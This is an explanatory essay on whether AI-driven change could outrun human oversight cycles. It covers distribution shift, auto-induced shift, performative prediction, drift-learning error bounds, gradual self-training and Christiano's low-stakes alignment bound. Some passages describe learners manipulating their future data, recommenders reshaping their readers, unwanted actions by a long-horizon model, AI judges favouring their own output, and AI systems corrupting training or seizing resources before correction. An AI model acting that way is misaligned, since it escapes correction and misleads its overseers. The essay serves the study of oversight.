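# Whether AI-driven change in the world would outrun human review, correction and retraining

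## The question: two rates and the distance between checks

Machine-learning systems learn from records of the past, and people then use them in a world that has since changed. The systems themselves cause some of that change. A program that recommends news changes what its readers want to read, and a program that did a large share of a country's research would change the country. People can respond by monitoring a system, correcting it and retraining it on newer records. Whether AI-driven change would outrun these efforts is a question in AI safety, the field concerned with keeping AI systems from causing serious harm. The answer depends on two rates: how fast conditions change and how fast people can complete a round of correction.

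### Training, shift and retraining

*Google Maps 101* (Lau, 2020) describes how the navigation app estimates travel time by combining live traffic readings with past patterns for each road. For example, cars on a Californian freeway might typically move at 65 miles an hour between six and seven in the morning and at 15 to 20 in the late afternoon. The model's training distribution is the range of situations in those records and how often each occurs. Most of them are ordinary rush hours, and a mass evacuation would barely appear.

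Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system learned from and those it is now used in. In early 2020, for example, lockdowns cut worldwide traffic by up to half, and patterns that had been reliable for most of thirteen years no longer were. The usual remedy is retraining, or fitting the model again to newer data. Google's engineers did something close to this when they changed their traffic model to favour patterns from the last two to four weeks over older ones.

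Distribution shift can be hard to see from the inputs alone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) writes the condition as P_train(x, y) ≠ P_deploy(x, y), where x is what the system observes and y is the outcome it should predict. The distribution of observations may stay the same while their relation to the outcomes changes. For example, a road may carry its usual number of cars at eight in the morning but clear in half the time because the school at the end of it has closed.

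The app also changes the traffic it predicts. When it predicts a jam, it sends drivers onto another route, and if enough of them take it, that route fills up.

### The argument and the reply

The worry about speed has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Learned behaviour has its best support near the conditions in which people trained and tested it.
2. AI systems that carry out very large tasks change those conditions.
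3. Correction takes human time.
4. So if conditions move far within one round of correction, systems act where nobody has checked them.

Experiments on how training carries over to new situations support the first premise. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) used further training to push three language models towards one of 24 traits at a time, such as cooperation or power-seeking, and measured how the other traits changed. Nine in ten runs moved the intended trait, but the side effects were harder to predict. Repeating the same training on other models predicted them fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.71 (1 would be a perfect ordering), the best result of any method. Claude Opus 5.5's forecasts, made by reasoning in advance, reached only about 0.35. These results come from only three models, two of them small.

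Tests have the same limit. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) argues that a test score carries over to actual use only if the two settings are connected in some way. In open-ended conversation, nobody can specify the mix of future inputs in advance, because what users type depends partly on the model's earlier replies.

As for the second premise, large tasks create conditions that nobody can reproduce in a test. Carlsmith, in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, points out that a developer cannot test today how an AI would behave once someone had cured cancer or invented nanotechnology. Such a test might be safe, but the conditions it requires do not exist yet. Research also changes the AI itself. According to *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes*, novel science requires an AI to learn new facts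 and skills along the way, so the system that finishes a project differs from the one people tested.

*AGI Ruin*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), offers a historical analogy for the two rates. Natural selection shaped humans to reproduce. Technology, including contraception, then developed very quickly by the standards of selection, and much of what had tied human behaviour to reproduction broke down at once. Yudkowsky acknowledges that this is a single case. The analogy is also imperfect because human overseers have some power to speed up their own work and hold technology back, while selection could do neither.

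The conclusion applies only if conditions move that far, and a system may still behave well in conditions where it hasn't been checked. Carlsmith, for example, is confident that a good friend would not commit murder given the chance, though the friend has never had the chance. An AI also has to behave safely only in the situations it will actually meet, not in every imaginable one.

Many developers accept the premises and reply that a very large total change can consist of many steps, each small enough to check before the next. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* applies this reply to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most mental work. The company once pictured AGI as a single sudden moment, but now regards the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and holds that the way to make the next one safe is to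 learn from the current one. Christiano's *Low-stakes alignment* gives the reasoning for cases where no small number of decisions matters much. After conditions shift, the system may behave poorly for a while, but if people keep retraining it on the new data, it adapts, and the total harm done in the meantime stays small.

The size of the steps depends on what one measures them against. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) assumes that general capabilities will grow fairly smoothly with computing power, research effort and data. If AI accelerates research, progress that is smooth relative to those inputs can still be a jump relative to time, and a dozen modest steps may fall within one month. The reply therefore also depends on having enough time between steps. Yudkowsky rejects it for a different reason, arguing that the dangerous problems lie past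 a threshold that no safe test can cross.

### Systems that shift their own data

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) named the kind of distributional shift that a system's own outputs or actions cause. A crash predictor trained on summer data faces ordinary distributional shift when the roads are snowy, whereas a recommender causes auto-induced shift when it changes its readers. Suppose a news site scores its recommender by how well it predicts clicks. The recommender can raise its score by predicting better or by making its readership easier to predict. Inflammatory articles may attract readers with extreme views and drive off moderate ones, changing who uses the site. Repeated exposure to a story may also make it more believable, changing what a given user will click.

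This kind of shift can be welcome. A collision alarm that works prevents some of the collisions it predicts. Krueger and colleagues were concerned about whether a learner would exploit the second route when its designers had meant it to use only the first, and they built two very simple tests to find out.

In one test, the learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so its best guess for each is zero. But guessing above 0.5 for one of them removes the randomness from the other in the next round. A learner that guesses high accepts a worse score now in exchange for easier predictions later. The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting gains half a point immediately but loses a full point in the next round. The designers set the agent to count only its present reward, so it should defect. Frequent cooperation shows that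 it is acting to change its future circumstances.

Plain learning algorithms almost always passed. The researchers also tested an outer layer of training that periodically replaced the worst fifth of a population of learners with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, these learners often failed both tests, although nobody had changed the score they were meant to maximise. Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of what each action is worth, failed the second test in three of five runs even without the outer layer.

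The same layer had a similar effect in a simulated news service. Recommenders became accurate sooner, and users' interests changed faster and further. The readership typically collapsed into a single type of user within a few hundred steps. Only learners above 60 percent accuracy produced the extra shift. One remedy was to rotate learners among copies of the environment so that none could benefit from changes it had made earlier. This brought behaviour close to normal in the simple tests but did not work in the news simulation.

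These are toy environments, and the simulation contained auto-induced shift by design. Still, the study shows that drift rate, the speed at which the distribution of situations moves, can depend on how developers train a system even when its stated goal stays fixed. A reviewer who watched only the accuracy figures would have recorded an improvement.

Most later work has been called performative prediction, a line of research that Perdomo and colleagues opened in 2020. It represents the world's response as a function that maps the deployed model to the data that follow. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a cycle in which developers fit a model, its release changes the data, they refit it, and they soon face the same problem again, while the model in use remains less than optimal.

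Repeated retraining can settle on a stable prediction. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) considers a video platform that shows a clip more prominently when it predicts a long watch time. Suppose that raising the prediction by ten minutes raises the actual watch time by five. In Hardt's model, each retraining then halves the remaining distance to a stable prediction. If the same increase raised the actual watch time by more than ten minutes, repeated retraining would move predictions further and further from a stable value, unless developers added a penalty that holds predictions down.

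The world also changes for reasons other than the model's influence, and Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, consider both sources of change together. They compare retraining on the latest data with always using a model that best fits the data its own use produces. Provided the model's influence is not too strong, they prove an upper limit on the extra error that builds up under retraining. The limit rises with how much the best-fitting model changes over time, so slow outside change keeps the extra error low, while rapid fluctuation could make it large.

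Reviewers may also misjudge a system's effects. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, find a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it. In their worst case, existing users change to match the predictions while the wider population changes to contradict them, so a check on existing users is falsely reassuring. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that AI systems may change the values people use to judge them. Reviewers whose standards have shifted with a system would underestimate how far it has moved.

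### The oversight cycle

An oversight cycle is one round of noticing a problem, diagnosing it, deciding what to do, correcting or retraining the system, and deploying the corrected version. Automatic retraining alone does not complete a cycle, because a traffic model, for example, can be retrained on last week's data without anyone asking whether it still serves drivers well.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a complete cycle of review, correction and retraining. During limited internal use of a model that works alone for long periods, the company noticed unwanted actions that its earlier tests had missed. It found that each step could look acceptable while the whole sequence did not, and that the model remembered instructions less well over long sessions. OpenAI paused access, trained the model to retain instructions, built new tests from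 the incidents, added a monitor that follows whole sequences, and replayed some of the earlier situations before restoring limited access. The pause kept the model from acting in unchecked conditions while people worked on it, and was feasible because few people were using the model. A system that hospitals or power grids depended on might have to keep running while it was being repaired.

For a system that stays in use, the quantity to watch is change per cycle, the distance conditions move during one oversight cycle:

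change per cycle ≈ drift rate × cycle length

Suppose conditions move one unit a week, always in the same direction, for a total of 52 units a year. Suppose too that each review takes effect at once, and that its tests support the system's behaviour until conditions have moved more than five units. The same yearly change then has very different consequences depending on the time between reviews.

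| Reviews a year | Cycle length | Change per cycle | Weeks a year beyond the checked range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 1 week | 1 unit | 0 |
| 4 | 13 weeks | 13 units | 32 |
| 1 | 52 weeks | 52 units | 47 |

If the world changed ten times as fast, weekly reviewers would face ten units of change per cycle, and the system would spend half of every week out of range. Reviewers would need 520 reviews a year, or about one every 17 hours, to get back to one unit per cycle.

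Frequent reviews don't help if each takes too long to produce a correction. If a team starts a review every Monday but needs six weeks to turn its findings into a corrected version, the version in use always reflects conditions six to seven weeks old. If conditions change by one unit a week, that version is always outside the five-unit range, despite 52 reviews a year. The measure that matters is latency, the delay between a system's decision and the first decision by a version that people have corrected in response.

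Real change is also uneven. Traffic in 2020 fell more in some weeks than in others, so an average drift rate would have given little warning of the sharpest drops.

### Three questions

Two questions follow from the formula. The first is how fast the world changes, which sets the drift rate and may differ between an economy, a science and a battlefield. The second is how fast people correct a system, from the first sign of trouble to having the repaired version in use.

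The formula does not determine whether a small step is safe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* finds no general rule that a larger distribution shift means a larger risk of catastrophe. A change confined to rare but grave cases can matter even when average performance holds steady. For example, a navigation model might keep its overall accuracy and fail only on the roads out of a burning town. Großmann gives the example of a small hacking group facing unfamiliar software. An AI system explains the architecture, reads the logs and adapts some existing code. It might properly do each of these things for anyone, but together they make possible an intrusion that the group would otherwise have abandoned.

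Correcting a model also changes it and can cause faults where reviewers are not looking, so the corrected version needs its own check. Hunter and colleagues found that further training on fifty examples of cooperative behaviour made all three of their models more willing to comply with harmful requests. Past success helps only in part. Carlsmith regards each move into a new set of dangerous situations as a new attempt with no room for error, although getting the first one right is some evidence about the next, and AI already made safe by then can help with the work.

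## How accurate a retrained model can stay while the world drifts

Retraining would keep a model up to date if people could collect unlimited data about current conditions, but those conditions change too soon. A team that trains only on this morning's examples has too few to learn from. If it adds older examples, some will come from conditions that have since changed. Learning theory quantifies the error that this tradeoff causes and shows how it grows as the world changes faster.

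### Recent data against plentiful data

Suppose a model sorts requests into safe and unsafe, and reviewers correctly label one request after another. The world changes slightly between one label and the next. Let Δ (delta) be the most that one such change can alter the error rate of any model the team might choose. Let ν (nu) be the VC dimension of the set of models the team can choose from. This measures the set's flexibility, and is the largest number of examples to which the models can assign every possible combination of labels. Rules that split a line at a single cut-off, with either side counting as unsafe, have a VC dimension of 2. More flexible models need more data because they can fit more patterns, including accidental ones.

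Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, set out the standard trade-off for a team that trains on the latest r examples. Two kinds of error add up:

- Statistical error arises because a finite sample misrepresents the distribution it comes from. It is of order √(ν/r), so four times as many examples halve it.
- Drift error arises because the older examples come from a different world. The oldest is about r steps away from the present, so this error is of order rΔ and doubles when the window of examples doubles.

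Their sum limits how much worse the trained model does than the best available model for the current moment. The sign ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor":

error ≲ √(ν/r) + rΔ

A longer window reduces statistical error and increases drift error, and the total is close to its minimum where the two are equal. Setting √(ν/r) = rΔ and squaring both sides gives ν/r = r²Δ², so r³ = ν/Δ². Putting that window back into either term gives the error:

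best window: r ≈ (ν/Δ²)^(1/3)

resulting error: of order (νΔ)^(1/3)

Philip Long proved in 1998 that a learner can reach this error. Without further assumptions about the drift, no method can improve on it by more than a constant factor. Mazzetto and Upfal prove a more general version of this limit, showing that for any algorithm, some sequence of changes will produce an error of this order at least one time in eight.

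The table compares a drift of one in a million per example with a drift ten times as fast. For illustration, all the unknown constants are set to 1 and ν is set to 10.

| Training window (examples) | Statistical error | Total error, Δ = 0.000001 | Total error, Δ = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.100 | 0.101 | 0.110 |
| 4,642 | 0.046 | 0.051 | 0.093 |
| 21,544 | 0.022 | 0.043 | 0.237 |
| 100,000 | 0.010 | 0.110 | above 1 (no guarantee) |

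At the slower rate, the balanced window holds about 21,500 examples and the total error is 0.043. If the drift becomes ten times faster, the balanced window shrinks by a factor of about 4.6, and a team that shortens its window to match would see its error rise by a factor of about 2.15, to 0.093. A team that missed the speed-up and kept the old window would have an error of up to 0.237, more than five times what it had before.

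Teams rarely know Δ, and until recently the theory required them to. Mazzetto and Upfal's algorithm finds a good window without it. It starts with the single latest example and keeps doubling the window. Before each doubling, it computes the largest difference in error rate that any possible model shows between the latest r examples and the latest 2r. If sampling noise could account for the difference, the algorithm doubles the window. Otherwise, the world has changed substantially within the longer window, and the algorithm stops. The resulting error is within a constant factor of what the best window would have given. However, computing the difference exactly is infeasible for many kinds of model, and approximations weaken the guarantee.

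The algorithm also does better when changes cancel out. Mazzetto and Upfal describe a world in which the correct labels in two narrow regions flip back and forth. Something changes at every step, but no earlier state differs from the present one by more than Δ. Old examples therefore stay useful, and with enough of them the error approaches Δ instead of its cube root. If Δ is one in a million, that means an error near 0.000001 instead of about 0.01. The error grows with how far the world has moved over the window, and a world that changes quickly but repetitively may not move far.

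The exponent depends on the assumptions. *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept* (Hanneke, Kanade and Yang, 2015) considers the case where labels have no noise and some available model always fits the truth perfectly. The best error is then of order √(νΔ), or about 0.003 with the numbers above. This is much lower than under the earlier assumptions, but drift that is ten times faster now multiplies the error by 3.2 instead of 2.15.

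Some systems learn continuously, adjusting their parameters slightly after each new example. In *Stochastic Optimization under Distributional Drift*, Cutler, Drusvyatskiy and Harchaoui (2021) find the same conflict for these systems, with the size of each adjustment in place of the window. Small adjustments fall behind the moving target and large ones pass on the noise in individual examples, so no size removes both problems. As long as drift is slow relative to noise, the distance from the target again grows with the cube root of the drift. It follows from their formula that once the adjustments reach their largest safe size, the distance eventually grows in direct proportion to the drift, so a world that drifts ten times as fast leaves the system ten times as far from the target.

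### How much review a faster world needs

The theory counts drift per example, but the world changes by the day. The two are linked by the rate at which people review:

Δ = change in the world per day ÷ human-reviewed examples per day

If conditions change by 0.001 a day and reviewers label 1,000 examples a day, Δ is one in a million and the best window covers about three weeks. If conditions change ten times as fast and reviewers keep labeling at the same rate, the best window shrinks to under five days and the error roughly doubles. If reviewers also label ten times as many examples, or 10,000 a day, Δ and the error return to their original levels.

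This proportionality doesn't depend on the cube root or on the type of model. If the world changes ten times as fast and reviewers supply ten times as many labels a day, the learner gets the same sequence of examples in a tenth of the time. Holding the error steady therefore requires the amount of review per day to rise in proportion to the rate of change.

At a given pace of change, the error is inversely proportional to the cube root of the amount of review. A tenfold shortfall in review therefore raises the error by a factor of only 2.15, but halving the error takes eight times as much review.

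Latency also has to fall tenfold, because the bound assumes that the newest training example comes from the present. In the example, labels that arrive 30 days late increase the error by as much as 0.03 at the original pace and 0.3 in the faster world. Hiring more reviewers to work in parallel doesn't reduce this added error.

These numbers are not forecasts for a large language model. The VC dimension of a network with a billion adjustable parameters is so large that the formula puts the worst-case error above 1, which guarantees nothing. In practice such models learn far better than that. The relation between drift and review is more likely than the error figures to apply to them.

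### Keeping up without fresh labels

Human labeling is the expensive part of retraining, so a model that could label new data itself might avoid this bottleneck. Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, studied one such method, called gradual self-training. People label only the first batch of data. A model trained on that batch labels the next, slightly different batch, a new model trains on those labels, and the process repeats through the final batch.

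In one of their tests, a model had to sort yearbook photographs of high-school seniors by gender. After training on labelled photographs from about 1905 to 1935, it was 98 percent accurate on other photographs from those years but only about 75 percent accurate on photographs from around 1970. Another test used handwritten digits that gradually rotated by up to 60 degrees, and a third used simulated data in which two clusters of points drifted. The researchers compared the accuracy of gradual self-training with that of three alternatives on data from the end of the drift.

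| Method | Simulated clusters | Rotating digits | Yearbook portraits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 47.7% | 31.9% | 75.3% |
| Self-training on the final data only | 49.6% | 33.0% | 76.9% |
| Self-training on all the data, pooled | 92.5% | 38.0% | 78.9% |
| Gradual self-training | 98.8% | 87.9% | 83.8% |

Training the model on the intermediate images pooled together, without their order, raised its accuracy on the digits by six percentage points over no adaptation. Training on them in order raised it by 56 points.

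The order of the data matters because a good classifier leaves a margin between its boundary and most examples. If no example moves further than the margin in one step, the model still labels most of them correctly, and a new model trained on those labels can redraw the boundary around their new positions. One large step may move examples across the boundary. Kumar and colleagues construct a case in which a perfect classifier gets every example wrong after two steps, and self-training on the final data does not improve it.

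The method also needs regularization, meaning constraints that keep the model's margins wide. The labels a model has just produced already match its predictions, so training on them without these constraints may leave its decisions unchanged. On the rotating digits, removing the constraints cut accuracy from 84 to 46 percent.

Mistakes accumulate because each model learns the errors of the one before. In Kumar and colleagues' bound, every step multiplies the loss by at least 2, and by 4 if each shift covers half the margin. Loss is their measure of error, which also counts correct answers that lie too close to the decision boundary. They construct a worst case in which the loss doubles every two steps even with unlimited unlabelled data. Starting from 1 percent, it would reach 50 percent within 14 steps. Even without drift, retraining a model on its own labels can double its loss.

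In practice, a fairly large number of steps often helps, which such rapid growth would seem to rule out. Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, derived a bound in which each step adds to the error instead of multiplying it. With T steps and n unlabelled examples per step, and leaving out a smaller term,

final error ≲ initial error + TΔ + T/√n

Here Δ is the average distance between one batch and the next, so TΔ is the length of the whole path. The last term is the noise that builds up as each model labels a finite batch. The bound can be consistent with the worst case above, because a path on which errors keep doubling must be long enough to account for them. On four datasets, Wang and colleagues found that the final error fell and then rose as they added steps.

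Taking more steps can weaken the guarantee when data are limited. Suppose a team has a million unlabelled examples to divide among its steps, with the constants again set to 1. The noise term is about 0.03 with ten steps of 100,000 examples, but it rises to 1 with a hundred steps of 10,000, at which point the bound no longer guarantees any accuracy. More frequent updates therefore need more data in total, so that each update has enough.

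Drift that later reverses does little harm if the model is retrained on fresh human labels, but under self-training the error bound grows with the total distance the data move, including any detour, because the model has to carry its labels through every stage. *Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2023) therefore recommends that anyone able to construct the intermediate data keep them close to the shortest path between the starting and final data. A team following real events cannot choose the path.

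Gradual change does not always help, as one of Kumar and colleagues' experiments shows. They mixed upright digits with digits already rotated by 55 to 60 degrees, rather than rotating every digit slowly, and raised the share of rotated ones by 5 percentage points at a time. The mix still changed gradually, but each rotated digit differed from the upright ones as much as it would have in a single jump. Gradual self-training reached 33.5 percent accuracy, against 33.0 percent for training on the final data directly. Small steps beat a large one when the individual cases change gradually, but a slow change in how often they occur is not enough. New technologies may well arrive in this second way, as rare cases that become common without ever having resembled the old ones.

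Better methods have since raised the scores. *Learning Domain Trajectories with Flow Matching for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2026) reports 97.0 percent accuracy on rotated digits and 87.6 percent on the portraits. The method still depends on intermediate data. Leaving those data out lowered accuracy on the digits more than any other change the researchers tried.

### When the model moves its own target

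Drift may also come from the model itself, as with auto-induced distribution shift, and then each retraining sets off another change. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out when this process settles. Their condition uses three quantities:

- ε (epsilon) limits how far the data move when the model's parameters move by one unit.
- γ (gamma) measures how sharply the model's loss curves upward around its best parameters.
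- β (beta) limits how strongly the slope of the loss responds to a change in the data or the parameters.

One round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If this ratio is below 1 (ε < γ/β), repeated retraining converges on a single stable model, one that already fits the data its own use produces. At a ratio of 0.5, ten rounds shrink the distance to it about a thousandfold, but at 0.95 they may remove only 40 percent of that distance. A company that released a new version every quarter would need two and a half years for ten rounds.

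If a model's predictions influence outcomes too strongly or too abruptly, retraining may never settle. In the simplest example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts one half or more, and 1 whenever it predicts less. If the model predicts 1, the outcome is 0. Retrained on that outcome, it predicts 0, and the outcome becomes 1. The predictions alternate forever and are completely wrong every time, although a constant prediction of one half would cut the squared error by three-quarters.

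Abrupt responses are common outside such examples. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) point to doctors who treat every patient whose predicted risk exceeds a fixed threshold. A tiny change in the prediction can then decide whether a patient gets treatment, and so change the outcome. They call the assumption that predictions influence outcomes weakly and smoothly "patently false in practice". Without that assumption, a stable model may not exist, or finding one may be computationally intractable.

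Farina and Perdomo's solution is to choose at random among several models. A stable mixture always exists, however people respond, and they show how to find one with relatively few deployments. They count deployments because releases are often scarcer than data. A large social media platform might collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but release a new model only a few dozen times a year. For a model with d parameters and a convex loss, the number of deployments is roughly d × log(1/error), ignoring constants and smaller factors. Ten parameters and a target error of 0.01 give about 46 deployments, which would take such a platform a year or more. A thousand parameters and a target of 0.001 give about 6,900, and in the worst case no method can do much better. Large models have billions of parameters, so they would need far too many deployments to guarantee a stable state this way,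 unless their influence on the world has some simpler structure.

The assumption that the same model always provokes the same response also becomes less plausible over a long series of deployments. Hardt relaxes it and lets outside conditions change between rounds. With a strong enough penalty on large predictions, the effect of the starting model still fades with retraining, but the retrained model may keep changing with those conditions and never settle. Two successive retrainings are enough to calculate how strongly predictions affect outcomes if nothing else changes, but when outside conditions change too, the same calculation can't separate the model's effect from theirs.

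Even if retraining settles on a stable and accurate model, that model can harm the people it describes. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default, charges more interest because of it, and so makes default more likely. Later data match the prediction, so retraining does not correct it.

A stable model does not necessarily have the lowest prediction error. In another example from Perdomo and colleagues, a model predicts a biased coin, and its prediction increases the bias. With a natural bias of 0.2 and a feedback strength of 0.2, retraining settles on a predicted bias of 0.25, which exactly matches the resulting coin. Predicting 0.33 gives a lower error because, although it slightly overstates the bias, it makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict. The news recommenders that Krueger and colleagues simulated could similarly gain by changing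 their readers. The model with the lowest error may therefore be the one that has interfered most with the world. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the stable and lowest-error models lie close together when the model's influence is weak relative to the curvature of the loss. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, warn that in general they can be far apart.

The effect on what people can learn is large even when few cases change. Rodemann and colleagues examined records of 60,147 German residents who had lost their jobs. Within two weeks, 1,816 of them, about 3 percent, had changed in at least one recorded feature. The researchers treated these changes as responses to a model that assigns people to job training, and calculated an upper limit on how much worse the retrained model could do on the whole population than on its training data. The limit was 0.30 in units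 of logistic loss, a scale on which always predicting a 50 percent chance scores 0.69. Of that 0.30, 0.29 came from the 3 percent who had changed and 0.01 from ordinary sampling error.

Repeatedly retraining a model on the same affected group can make it less accurate. The bound on its error grows exponentially with the number of rounds if the feedback is strong, and levels off if it is weak. The recommended alternative is to use the original model for new people, and to use the records of those already affected to estimate how the wider population will respond.

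### Language models that learn from their own output

Language models have a feedback loop of this kind, because text they write ends up in the data for later models. *RAG Collapse* (2026) illustrates the danger with a die. Someone rolls a fair die ten times without getting a 2, then reweights the die to match the results. The chance of a 2 is now zero, so no later roll can bring it back. The chance that ten rolls eliminate at least one face this way is 73 percent. Rare situations are the most likely to disappear from what a model learns, including many that reviewers would most want it to handle well.

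Fresh human data can stop a retrained model from drifting away from the original data. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (2026) reviews experiments in which models trained repeatedly on their own output stopped reflecting the original data altogether when they received too little new real data. Hardt finds that if some real data enter every round, they act as a fixed signal, and the influence of the starting model can fade. *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (2025) finds that the make-up of the training data also affects the size and direction of the shift.

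The drift is hard to measure inside such a loop. According to *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026), which extends the theory to language models that train on their own results, uncertainty from one round carries into the next. An error estimate that treats each retraining as a new start will understate the uncertainty.

### What the bounds leave out

The results that use human labels treat those labels as correct. Random labeling errors average out over many examples, but systematic ones don't. If reviewers misjudge the same 5 percent of cases in the same way every time, a model that matches them perfectly is wrong on those cases, and training on more of their labels only brings a model closer to making the same mistakes.

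Handing the labelling to AI may introduce errors of this sort. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) reviews evidence that language models favour their own output when they act as judges, and that the better they recognise it, the stronger the preference. It recommends grading an AI agent on what external systems record rather than on the agent's own account of its work. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) suggests testing each new round against a fixed set of human-labelled examples kept out of training, which would reveal a model drifting away from human judgement. But the fixed set also goes out of date as the world changes, so people would have to keep replacing it.

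A limit on drift per example also rules out sudden jumps. Hanneke and colleagues allow for jumps by letting the drift rate vary, and their algorithm works without advance notice of the changes. Immediately after a complete break with the past, their bound gives no useful limit on the error, and it improves only as new labels arrive. For ν = 10 and constants of 1, the bound would be about 0.23 after a hundred new examples and 0.05 after a thousand. Recovery could therefore take a day or a month, depending on how quickly a team can label a thousand examples.

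Finally, all of these errors are averages. Suppose one request in a million could lead to a disaster. Mishandling every such request would add only 0.000001 to a model's error rate, and reviewers would probably never see a case. A window of 21,500 examples has about a 2 percent chance of containing one, and the shorter window suited to a world that changes ten times as fast has less than a half percent chance. Faster change therefore raises the average error and also gives a well-run team fewer examples in which to notice rare failures.

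## When errors between corrections are affordable

Even a well-run team cannot eliminate a model's errors while the world keeps changing. How much this matters depends on how much harm each error does and whether people can recover from it. In *Low-stakes alignment* (2021), Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, set out the conditions under which people can recover from errors.

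Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if no small group of decisions matters much. People then care only about a system's average behaviour over periods much longer than the time they need to collect new data and retrain. For example, a shop that lets an AI system choose its web advertisements may lose some sales in a bad week, but it can make them up later. The condition applies to all AI systems together, so they must be collectively unable to corrupt the training process or seize control of resources before retraining changes their behaviour.

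Christiano divides AI alignment, the problem of getting AI to act as people intend, into finding a good training objective and preventing catastrophes. In a low-stakes setting, people only need to find a good objective.

### The bound

The formal definition uses four quantities:

- T is the number of decisions the system makes.
- U is the expected value of the future if the system makes a given decision now and an aligned system makes every later one.
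- ρ (rho) is the most that any single decision can change U.
- k is the latency, counted in decisions. People can train the system on everything up to decision t before it has to make decision t + k.

The goal is to keep the total loss, compared with an aligned system, within

O(ρk√T)

where O means "up to a constant factor". The product ρk is the most damage the system can do before a correction takes effect, and the bound is useful only if this is small compared with everything at stake. The total grows more slowly than the number of decisions, so the average loss per decision, ρk/√T, shrinks with use. A system that makes a hundred times as many decisions with the same latency k has a tenth of the average loss.

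### Why retraining would be enough

Suppose reviewers can calculate U and so score every decision perfectly. The total loss is then the sum of the losses from individual decisions. If an aligned system could achieve a value of 100, and the AI's first decision lowers the achievable value to 98, the loss from that decision is 2. If its second decision is as good as an aligned system's and its third lowers the achievable value to 97, the total loss is 2 + 0 + 1 = 3. The sum works for any number of decisions because each loss is measured from the value still achievable after the previous decision.

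Each of these losses compares the AI with an aligned system in a situation the AI has reached. People can therefore train it on the decisions that come up, without having to anticipate difficult ones. Distribution shift becomes tolerable because the AI can make mistakes in new situations at first, as long as it learns to handle those situations before the losses add up.

Results from online learning, the study of systems that learn while in use, limit the sum. They are stated in terms of regret, the extra loss compared with the best model in hindsight. If the target model stays fixed, stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model slightly after each batch of examples, has regret of order √T. The proof also requires the loss to be convex, meaning shaped like a single bowl, with no separate dips where training could get stuck. Christiano works through the case k = 1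 and expects longer delays to behave similarly.

The bound is a conjecture for neural networks, because their losses are not convex. Christiano argues that when training fails to find the best network, this limits aligned and unaligned systems alike, so the fair comparison is with the best model that training can find. Any satisfactory alignment method must also show that an aligned model is not much harder to find than an unaligned one, which is most of what the bound requires.

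*Online Non-Convex Learning* (Suggala and Netrapalli, 2019) closes part of the gap by proving that regret of order √T over T decisions is possible without convexity, if an optimiser can always find a nearly best model for the past data with some random noise added. Practitioners often manage something like this with neural networks. But the bound also grows as d^(3/2), where d is the number of parameters. If the constants are 1, a model with a thousand parameters would need a billion decisions before the bound guaranteed anything, and a model with a billion parameters would need 10²⁷.

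Networks trained on one task after another can also gradually lose the ability to learn. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) found that they eventually did no better than a shallow network. Abrupt changes seem to cause much of this loss. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (Liu and Mou, 2026) replaced sudden switches between tasks with gradual ones, and the networks kept their ability to learn for longer. Christiano's conjecture is therefore more likely to hold in a world that changes slowly than in one that changes fast.

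Gradual change may only postpone the problem. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, repeatedly trained language models on eight languages in turn, and after each cycle measured how efficiently a copy could learn Vietnamese. Models with 5 and 12 million parameters started to get worse at this after the first cycle, and one with 83 million after the seventh. Even models trained on a constant mixture of languages eventually got worse. The largest model had 314 million parameters, far fewer than leading systems. Developers can avoid the problem by training a new network from scratch, but that usually takes longer than updating the old one and so increases k.

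### Ten times as many decisions

If AI makes ten times as many decisions a day and retraining takes the same number of days, k and T both rise tenfold. Under Christiano's bound, the average loss per decision can then rise by a factor of 10/√10, or about 3.2.

Results on learning with delayed feedback are more encouraging. *Slow Learners are Fast* (Langford, Smola and Zinkevich, 2009) proves that for convex losses the total loss is at most 4FL√(kT), where F measures how far apart the available models are and L how steeply their losses can change. FL corresponds roughly to ρ. This bound grows with the square root of the delay, whereas Christiano's grows linearly.

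*A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization* (Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy, 2026) traces the √(kT) form to a simple argument from 2002. If T decisions are dealt out in turn to k separate learners, each learner makes only one decision in every k, so its feedback always arrives before its next turn. Each learner faces T/k decisions and loses an amount of order √(T/k), so together they lose an amount of order k × √(T/k) = √(kT). No method can improve on this order in the worst case. Langford and colleagues show that if cases arrive in runs of k identical ones, a learner can make the same mistake k times before it can respond.

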